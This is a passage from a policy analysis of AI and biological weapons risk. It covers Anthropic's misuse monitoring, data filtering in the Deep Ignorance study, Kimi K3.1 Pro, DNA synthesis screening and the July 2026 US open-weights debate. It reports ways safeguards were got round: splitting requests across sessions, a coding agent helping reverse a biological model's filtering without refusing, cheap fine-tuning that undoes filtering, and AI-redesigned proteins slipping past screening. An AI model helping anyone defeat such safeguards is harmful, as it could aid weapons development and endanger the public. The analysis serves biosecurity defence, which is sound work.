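The disclosure is still the best public evidence on whether a closed developer can recognise a dangerous project when each request looks innocent, a question the Llama 2 dispute left open. A case outside biology bears on this more directly. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole project. Anthropic eventually worked out what the project was and banned the accounts, but by then its safeguards had let some requests through and the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. This suggests that monitoring can catch people who split up their questions, but perhaps only after they have received a good deal of help.

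Nobody outside Anthropic can say how often it catches people misusing Claude in biology. The five cases it published might be nearly all the serious misuse or a small part of it. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and because it sells closed models, it benefits when people think closed models are safer.

If the scientist in the May case had used an open model such as GLM-5.2, the requests might have gone unnoticed. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so there is little reason to assume that it was looking for such requests even on its own service. If the scientist had run the model on a private computer, no AI company would have seen the requests.

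In another similar case reported by Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on locally installed language models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the consultant's work with Claude but did not affect the system.

Running a model privately, however, hides only the conversation with it. Somebody still has to read a grant application, and laboratory work involves colleagues, suppliers and inspectors. These checks don't depend on the model, though they may do little if a military institute is paying for the research. Guerra also expects model safeguards to achieve least against this kind of user. An institute with its own scientists could presumably run an open model, or write the application without one. Monitoring seems more valuable against an individual who has no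 colleagues to ask and may not know how to run a large model privately.

Stricter closed models also give honest scientists a reason to prefer open ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic kept lighter safeguards on older models because it thought those models couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous work. Leong writes that the newer Claude Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology questions entirely. A vaccine researcher whose questions are refused may well download an open model like GLM-5.2. Restricting open models would then hurt that researcher more than it would have when closed models answered such questions, unless closed developers gave verified scientists access to those answers.

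### Help with more than one step

The objection that a model speeds up only one step dates from when people mostly used language models to find and explain information. Language models can now also act as agents, carrying out a series of tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of those tasks involve specialised AI tools for biology.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents at RAND and found that they could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which might let people with less expertise use them. Designing a weapon requires more than this, because an agent that can choose and run a suitable program may still be unable to tell whether the result would work. Lee and colleagues recommend testing design ability separately.

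In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents might help people modify these tools or build new ones, as well as operate them. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on an open-weight biological model whose developers had filtered certain dangerous material out of its training data. The agent refused none of her requests, and with its help she partly reversed the effects of the filtering, repeating a result that had taken an expert several weeks.

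This is one case with no comparison group, and Righetti and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Lukosiute could use code that the expert hadn't had, and her engineering training must have helped. The altered model did better on the material used to train it, but its improvement on new examples was not statistically significant. They think the danger from this model is low, partly because better ones are already public. Their result is more worrying as a sign of how quickly agents could remove the need for programming skill.

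But programming skill may not be the main obstacle. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the data behind it had cost about $12 billion to collect. If a harmful tool needed data that nobody had gathered or published, a better agent would make little difference. Guerra told Axios that pharmaceutical companies already keep much of their data and many of their tools private, and that she worries more about what universities and research institutes publish. More than 100 researchers have endorsed testing biological models for such risks before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2.5% of the models were tested.

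Language models now help with design as well as planning, and the Cambridge trial suggests that they give some modest help in the laboratory. A novice who wants to copy a known virus has no use for design tools, but an agent that can operate them could matter a lot to a trained group trying to make something worse than what exists in nature. Agents don't give either kind of attacker materials or equipment, which is why Righetti and colleagues want governments to strengthen physical controls.

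Claude Code is a closed product, so restricting open-weight language models would not have stopped Lukosiute. Righetti and colleagues showed a draft to the safety teams of the leading AI companies and offered to delay publication, for example by up to 90 days, if the companies needed time to respond. Anthropic could use such a warning to make Claude Code refuse similar work for everyone. If open agents stay only a few months behind, people will soon be able to download one with the same ability, and its developer won't be able to make every copy refuse such work.

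## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can't make every copy of an open model refuse dangerous questions, so they can instead try to release a model that lacks the knowledge to answer them. The usual method is data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the training data. Anyone can still download, run and alter the model. If filtering protected people as well as withholding the weights does, a ban would be hard to call proportionate, because filtering is less restrictive.

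In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of this idea in language models. They trained otherwise similar models with and without text on dangerous biology. Filtering out that text was more than ten times as hard to undo as the other safeguards they tried, but they wrote that undoing it was still not very hard in absolute terms.

### How the researchers filtered the data

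The Deep Ignorance team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Language models train on hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the team built a two-stage filter.

In the first stage, a language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subjects the team wanted to remove. A program then searched every training document for those terms. It kept any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection.

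The flagged documents went to a classifier, a small AI model that the team had trained on labelled examples to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology and other text. The team discarded documents that the classifier scored above a cut-off, so they could keep a harmless article that happened to mention pathogens twice. Because the classifier read only the flagged documents, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the language model.

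O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the specialised text used near the end of training. For a milder version, they used the classifier on the late-stage text and removed only about 5% of it. Because all the models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, any large difference in their knowledge of biology probably came from the filter.

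### What the models knew afterwards

Deep Ignorance measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by specialists. The questions cover subjects close to biological weapons, but the answers are meant to be harmless. Researchers call this a proxy test because it measures knowledge related to the danger instead of the danger itself.

The test was flawed because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

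O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the filtered model. They tested it on 53 subjects outside biology, as well as common sense, reading comprehension, and high-school and college biology. But they left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The finding therefore doesn't cover the scientists most likely to notice a loss, such as vaccine researchers, who might find the filtered model much less useful.

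Removing whole documents probably makes that loss larger than necessary, since a useful paper may contain only one worrying passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studies filtering individual tokens instead.

Deep Ignorance also reports attempts to undo the filtering and compares filtering with circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a finished model to disrupt how it processes dangerous subjects.

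| What the team did to the model | Data filtering | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on unrelated text | No effect | Quickly stopped working |
| Trained it further on the removed subject | Held up for as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Gave it a passage containing the answer | Did not stop it answering | Largely stopped it answering |

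A step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights. The result for unrelated text matters for honest users because companies often train an open model further on their own documents, and could accidentally destroy a safeguard like circuit-breaking. Filtering would survive this training, provided the documents didn't cover the removed subject.

### Whether 10,000 steps is a lot

The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing, which is unlikely to deter even a student, let alone a terrorist group.

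Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, and O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it may be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the material was fairly harmless. Dangerous text would probably take more expertise to collect. But nobody has measured how good the text must be, so the size of this obstacle is a guess.

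If they are right, filtering protects best against novices, who don't know which papers matter. It protects less against trained biologists, but they also need the model's knowledge least. Like any safeguard on an open model, filtering would stop protecting against novices once a competent group undid it and published the modified model.

Developers might be able to make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed the unwanted subject while the model was learning everything else. They tested this on a model with one billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much additional training text as it did after filtering alone. But stronger suppression can weaken some of the model's other abilities.

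Teaching the models false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed them into the training data. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy test. They suspected that text that merely sounded like biology had helped the models guess.

### Dangerous text supplied by the user

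Filtered models can still use information supplied in their prompts. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract along with each question. A user could supply the missing information by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack tested.

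O'Brien and colleagues reply that the uplift is limited, because the person could have found the same information with a search engine and no model. This is a fair answer to worries about bare facts, but a weaker one to the argument from the Llama 2 dispute that a model is dangerous because it explains scattered papers to people who couldn't understand them alone.

The experiment doesn't show that a filtered model can do that, though. The team deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract. Finding a fact in one paragraph is much easier than turning ten papers into a plan that works, or working out why an experiment failed. A model that had never learned virology might do badly at those tasks even with the papers in front of it. Someone could test this by comparing novices who have a filtered model and web access with novices who have only the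 web, but the 2025 study didn't.

### How far the proxy is from a weapon

WMDP-Bio tests whether a model knows certain facts, not whether it can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, operate other software or guide a beginner through weeks of work. The Cambridge trial suggested that a high score on a written test is weak evidence of danger. A low score is somewhat better evidence of safety, since a model that lacks the basic facts about a subject is unlikely to give good advice on it.

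Even the unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original test, only slightly above the longest-answer trick's score. They did not train any of the models to hold a conversation or follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a weak model, which is easier than keeping it out of a strong one.

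Filtering also can't remove help that looks like ordinary science. Thousands of laboratories grow cells and assemble DNA every week, and a model trained without any information about such techniques would be useless to most biologists. If the developer leaves that information in, the model will explain the techniques to anyone. Filtering would do more to prevent help that requires knowledge specific to dangerous pathogens.

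### Larger models and models of genetic sequences

The most capable open models are hundreds of times larger than the ones in the experiment. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it learned. But filtering might also remove more knowledge from a larger model, because it would have learned more from the deleted text.

The evidence so far favours filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects, while the gap on other subjects stayed small. Larger filtered models also regained relatively less of the removed knowledge from a fixed amount of further training. But the largest model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*,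 and Roland and colleagues say they haven't verified that the trend continues at the scale of leading models.

Results from specialised biological models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues cite Black and colleagues (2025), who found that further training could partly restore some worrying abilities in Evo 2, an open model trained on filtered genetic sequences. Maiwald and colleagues also found that protein models could relearn, with little compute, most of what filtering had removed.

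These findings may not carry over to language models. Genetic and protein sequences are mostly in public databases, sorted by organism, so what a developer left out is easy to find. Practical knowledge about weapons is scattered across many kinds of text, and some of it was never published, so it should be harder to put back into a language model. But a language model can learn about an excluded subject indirectly, from a textbook, a news story or a document the user supplies, whereas the protein models picked up little about one family of viruses from data on the others. A filter for a language model therefore has to catch many more kinds of document.

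Filtering is not yet a proven substitute for withholding a model that is far ahead of every other open model. It is a much better candidate when the model is close to what people can already download, because withholding such a model would achieve little.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Roland and colleagues work at AE Studio, a technology company, or Anthropic, except for one independent researcher. Their paper mainly describes a way to avoid choosing between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. They give the model a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on virology papers always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module and publish the rest.

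In tests, a model without its module behaved much like one trained on filtered data. The developer needed one training run instead of five to produce five versions with different knowledge. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, which matters because labelling training data well is a major difficulty at scale (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). When half the data had no labels, filtered models still predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while modular models did about as well as one 60% of the way through.

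A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the full model to verified scientists through its own service. That would answer much of the vaccine researcher's complaint. But the developer would have to protect the full version from theft, and some useful knowledge may be too entangled with dangerous knowledge for any module to separate. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

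### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a prominent Chinese developer, has described filtering an open model's training data to limit hacking skills rather than biological knowledge. It announced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data while keeping general coding skills. The model solved 81.0% of the problems in Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. No independent group has verified the scores.

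TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had made the weights public on Hugging Face.

The filtering reduced the model's skill only slightly. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test, according to *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on the technology site kv.by. Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. That put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. On this test, at least, the result fits Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

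Moonshot also filtered later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says the company removed the material from the middle phase of training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3. Anything K3 had learned about hacking could therefore remain. The models that showed strong resistance in *Deep Ignorance* had never seen the removed documents, so the hacking ability of Moonshot's model may be easier to restore.

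There is no sign that Moonshot did the same for biology. The reports on K3.1 Pro mention only cyber data, though the company may have filtered biological data without saying so. IT之家 lists a score of 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, close to the 81.9 of the closed Claude Opus 5.5. The score shows that the model is good at biology, but not whether it has dangerous knowledge, since a well-filtered model could keep most of its ordinary biology knowledge.

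### Who would filter without being told to

Filtering takes little computing power, but the developer has to decide what to remove before training, months before anyone can test the finished model. Correcting a mistake could mean another expensive training run. The filtered model may also lose customers in medicine and biology to a rival's unfiltered model. If filtering does prevent an attack, nearly all the benefit goes to other people, and the developer will never know it happened.

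Still, Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering. A company may filter because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or stricter laws. The week before Moonshot's announcement, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology. The proposal suggests why a Chinese company might want to be seen acting on hacking before biology, though it may not have influenced Moonshot, which must have begun filtering earlier. Developers that also sell access to their models have another reason to filter if modular training works, because they could charge verified customers for the knowledge they leave out of the public version.

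Voluntary filtering protects people most when the developer is ahead of its rivals. kv.by reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so knowledge missing from it might not have been available from any equally capable open model. This protection lasts only until a rival publishes a comparable model without filtering. A government could make filtering a condition of release, but only for developers it can regulate.

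It would also need a way to check the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what it removed or how it had tested the result. Publishing the weights makes part of this easier, since outside researchers can download K3.1 Pro and test its knowledge of biology, but they can't compare it with the unfiltered version unless Moonshot gives them access.

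## Gene synthesis screening: stopping an attack at another step

Data filtering and bans on release both act on the AI model. But an attacker also has to obtain materials, and a government could concentrate on that step instead. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued for this approach in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024. The best-developed measure of this kind is gene synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check who their customers are and what they order. The US government tightened its screening rules on 5 November 2026, but they still apply only to people and organisations that receive federal research money.

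### Ball's case against regulating the model

Ball doubted that language models alone gave an attacker much that the internet didn't, but his main argument was about enforcement. He wrote that software is a form of knowledge and that governments are bad at stopping knowledge from spreading. Terrorists would ignore a law on AI models that honest companies obeyed. To keep useful models away from terrorists, a government would have to remove open models from the internet, along with many scientific datasets and the programming tools people use to build new models. He thought this would take something like China's national internet filter.

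Ball also expected any legal threshold based on computing power to go out of date quickly. In late 2023 the French company Mistral published an open model that matched OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 at about a quarter of the size. Some biological models are already cheap to train. Ball estimated that one for designing mRNA sequences would cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers.

Laboratory equipment is physical and specialised, so a government can regulate it strictly with little effect on what people may say or study. Ball proposed export controls on machines that make DNA and RNA, compulsory screening of DNA orders, and diplomacy to get other countries to do the same. He also wanted identity checks on customers of data centres and of cloud laboratories, automated facilities that run experiments for remote customers.

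Ball's argument is strong against trying to remove every useful model from the world, but weaker against a rule for the few companies that can train the largest open models. Such a rule would bind the publisher, and a terrorist can't download a model that nobody has published. The $1,000 model is a narrow tool, whereas the computing for gpt-oss probably cost millions. Ball's point still holds to the extent that no single country can bind every publisher, and in mid-2026 the best open model came from a Chinese company.

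His distinction between AI and everything else is also less clear than he suggests. A government can use identity checks at data centres to learn who is training or running AI models, but not who is buying DNA.

### How suppliers screen an order

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it and send it by post. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that someone could misuse this service to obtain a toxin gene or even reconstruct a whole virus.

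Screening covers both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from known dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software flags an order, the supplier has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from ASPR in the US health department, recommends keeping a record of any transfer of a flagged sequence. Neither check is much use alone, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if an unknown buyer ordered it.

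Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site. No supplier sees what the owner makes, so screening has to happen inside the machine or before it starts.

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA, and to the screening software that private groups wrote in the following years. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes an industry protocol that member companies commit to following, and notes that several screening tools are free. Many suppliers would like the law to require screening, because companies that screen now compete with companies that avoid the expense.

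Screening coverage is still incomplete. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Even if 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those caught a dangerous one, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have only a 72% chance of being caught, and a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have almost none. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

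### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States first tied screening to federal money in 2024. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement came out 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must:

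- screen every order above a short minimum length, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must not run a job unless verified software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test suppliers by sending them fake orders for dangerous sequences, whereas the old framework relied mostly on suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

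Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside it. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This gap weakens the measure as a defence against terrorism, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarises what several biosecurity experts told *Science* about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its key wording left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without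 synthesising it.

Other attack routes don't involve ordering DNA. The FBI traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to a US Army laboratory, so screening would not have stopped that attack. Controls on moving finished material also have gaps. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, US border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

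Congress could close the gap for private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, introduced on 31 August 2026, is still in committee. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to introduce it in that Congress, because bills lapse when a Congress ends.

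In October 2024 the British government issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that sells only in its own country would not have that incentive.

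### Testing the software on AI-redesigned proteins

Software that looks for known sequences may miss a dangerous sequence that someone has rewritten. A team led by Microsoft tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The team used AI design tools to produce altered versions of known harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening software that suppliers use. There were more than 75,000 altered versions, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

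Thousands of the variants got through, and some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The team then worked with the software's makers to fix it. A companion paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the tools afterwards caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

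About 3% of the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to be harmful still escaped screening. Nobody made the proteins, and many of those that escaped might do nothing harmful. An attacker would face the same uncertainty and would need laboratory work to resolve it. The attacker would also risk an investigation if an order were flagged. Someone who ordered one of the likeliest variants at random would be about 32 times as likely to be flagged as to escape detection.

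The study has limited relevance to open-weight language models because the team used specialised protein design tools. Restricting language models would not have closed this gap in screening, though agents that can operate such tools could help more people exploit it.

The makers of the screening software sent out their fixes before the paper appeared, and suppliers could install them at once. The developer of an open model can't update the safeguards in every copy, so a weakness that the model creates may be easier to repair at the DNA supplier than in the model.

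However, Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody has to keep paying for repairs. Lists of known threats also have a limit that updates can't remove. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that they won't suffice once people can easily design new organisms, a capability it judged to be considerably beyond the best AI systems. The Hindustan Times article reports a step in that direction, an August 2026 study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

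Screening would be better if it checked what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. The 2024 framework was due to move to that standard on 13 October 2026, but eleven days earlier Ram noted that the government had not issued the promised guidance (*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 2026). Under the new policy, NIST maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the method for deciding what belongs on it.

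### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND published a strategy for preventing a pandemic-scale attack. Axios reports that it contains nine measures under four aims. The last column of the table combines Guerra's judgements about lone actors and states with inferences from how each kind of measure works.

| Line of defence | Examples | Whom it might stop |
|---|---|---|
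| Control of information | Model safeguards; risky data and tools reserved for verified scientists | Lone actors |
| Control of materials | Gene synthesis screening | People who have to buy DNA and can't pass as legitimate customers |
| Early detection | Real-time monitoring for signs of misuse | Groups whose preparations leave traces, perhaps including states |
| Response and attribution | Public health preparedness; tracing an attack to its source | States and others with something to lose |

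RAND treats hospitals and vaccines partly as deterrence, since an attack that doctors could contain quickly is less worth attempting. Attribution also deters attackers who fear punishment, but it would do little against a group that expects to die or wants the world to end.

That is one reason to have several layers. Guerra gives another, which is that people will find a way round any single measure, including closed models, so she wants "friction along the entire pathway". Each layer also misses some attackers. A state can make its own DNA, so screening would not delay it for long, and a lone amateur may never leave enough traces for an intelligence service to notice.

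*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends a similar mixture of measures, including filters on biological design tools, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks on audit logs before anyone synthesises DNA.

The layers also have drawbacks. Much of the biological data that worries Guerra is public because scientists use it to find treatments, and restricting it could slow that work. She proposes tiered access, which already exists for some human genome data, and told RAND's interviewer that the goal was "managed access and not blanket prohibitions".

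### When one model helps at two barriers

Layers multiply. Suppose an attacker has to get past two barriers, such as a lack of laboratory knowledge and the screening of a DNA order, and each stops 90% of attempts. If the barriers are independent, so that getting past one says nothing about the chance of getting past the other, the share that gets through both is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

That is 1%, or 10 attempts in 1,000. A third barrier of the same strength would cut it to 1 in 1,000.

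Independence is a strong assumption, because a capable model could help an attacker past both barriers. In another example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 attackers have such a model, and each barrier still stops 90% when tested on all 1,000.

| | With the model | Without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance of passing each barrier | 55% | 5% | 10% on average |
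| Past one barrier | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Past both | About 30 | About 2 | About 32 |

About 32 attackers succeed instead of 10. More than half of those who pass the knowledge barrier have the model, so the DNA supplier faces an unusually well-prepared group and stops only about two thirds of them. A government that tested each barrier separately would find that each stops 90% of attackers, and would underestimate the number of successful attackers by a factor of about three. In the extreme case, where everyone who passes one barrier also passes the other, 100 attackers would get through, as many as with a single barrier.

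How much real models help at both barriers is uncertain. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading model. Gupta and colleagues found no "material uplift" for biology. Both findings concern plans on paper. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, DNA assembly was one of the tasks on which models did worst. A later SecureBio and RAND analysis of participants' transcripts, mentioned in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, though better models may do so less often.

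Screening customers will probably hold up better against AI help than screening sequences, as long as suppliers do more than read a form. AI design tools have already produced sequences that the screening software missed, but a model can't as easily get someone a job at a recognised laboratory.

### Does screening make restriction unnecessary?

Good screening makes restricting models less valuable, because it stops some of the people a model has helped. Suppose publishing a model would lead ten more attackers to reach the point of ordering DNA. Without screening, withholding the model would keep all ten from getting it. With screening that stops 90% of them, withholding the model would keep only one more attacker from getting the DNA. But if five of the ten used a route that screening doesn't cover, 5.5 would get through on average, and restriction would still be more than half as valuable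 as it would be without screening. Both results assume that the model doesn't also help people evade screening.

Under the legal test for proportionality, screening is clearly a milder measure than restricting open-weight models. It places little burden on most honest customers, and it works whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed model or no model. If a government could adopt only one of the two measures, it should choose screening.

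The test also requires the milder measure to work as well as restriction, and present screening wouldn't. It misses private buyers in the United States, machines already in laboratories, many foreign suppliers and anyone who obtains an organism without ordering its DNA. Ball was right that physical controls deserve more attention than they were getting in 2024, but they don't yet support his stronger claim that AI is the wrong place to intervene. As with data filtering, much depends on how far a model is ahead of other open models. Even patchy screening is a better response than restriction if the model has close rivals, but if it has a long lead, a government could reasonably want both until it had closed the largest gaps in screening.

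That will take time. The American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, and only for federal grantees. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, anyone will by then be able to download a model as capable as the best closed models of June 2027.

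## Kimi K3 and the choice between a ban and conditions on release

That forecast assumes that governments will keep letting developers publish weights. In July 2026 it was briefly unclear whether the United States would. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced an open model that rivalled the best American ones, and US officials discussed sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open models before backing off.

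The restrictions discussed would have done very little to prevent biological weapons, because attackers would have ignored them and could still have found the models online. Requiring tests before release is a better idea, but a government can impose them only on developers within its jurisdiction.

### Three weeks in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) describes it as the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and reports that its test results caused AI stocks to fall. It was the first Chinese model to top a major coding ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

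On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that K3 had revived the effort. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries had spent weeks debating how far to intervene. They held off after objections from Silicon Valley.

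Twenty-five companies and groups published their objections on 24 July in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face also signed. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include EleutherAI, which helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.

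Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, the day K3's weights became public. By then, no American decision could keep K3 off the internet.

### Competition, copying, hacking and biology

Most of the argument was about American companies moving to Chinese models because they were cheaper and good enough, not about biological weapons. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that by October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese, and that some people in Washington fear American companies will become dependent on Chinese models.

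The administration also accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defends ordinary distillation but condemns covert copying on an industrial scale. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

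If the accusation is true, the main effect on biological risk is that open models catch up sooner. Fable 5 reportedly refuses dual-use biology questions, so its answers would contain little of the most dangerous knowledge. A model trained on those answers might still get better at reasoning, and could apply that skill to biology it had learned elsewhere.

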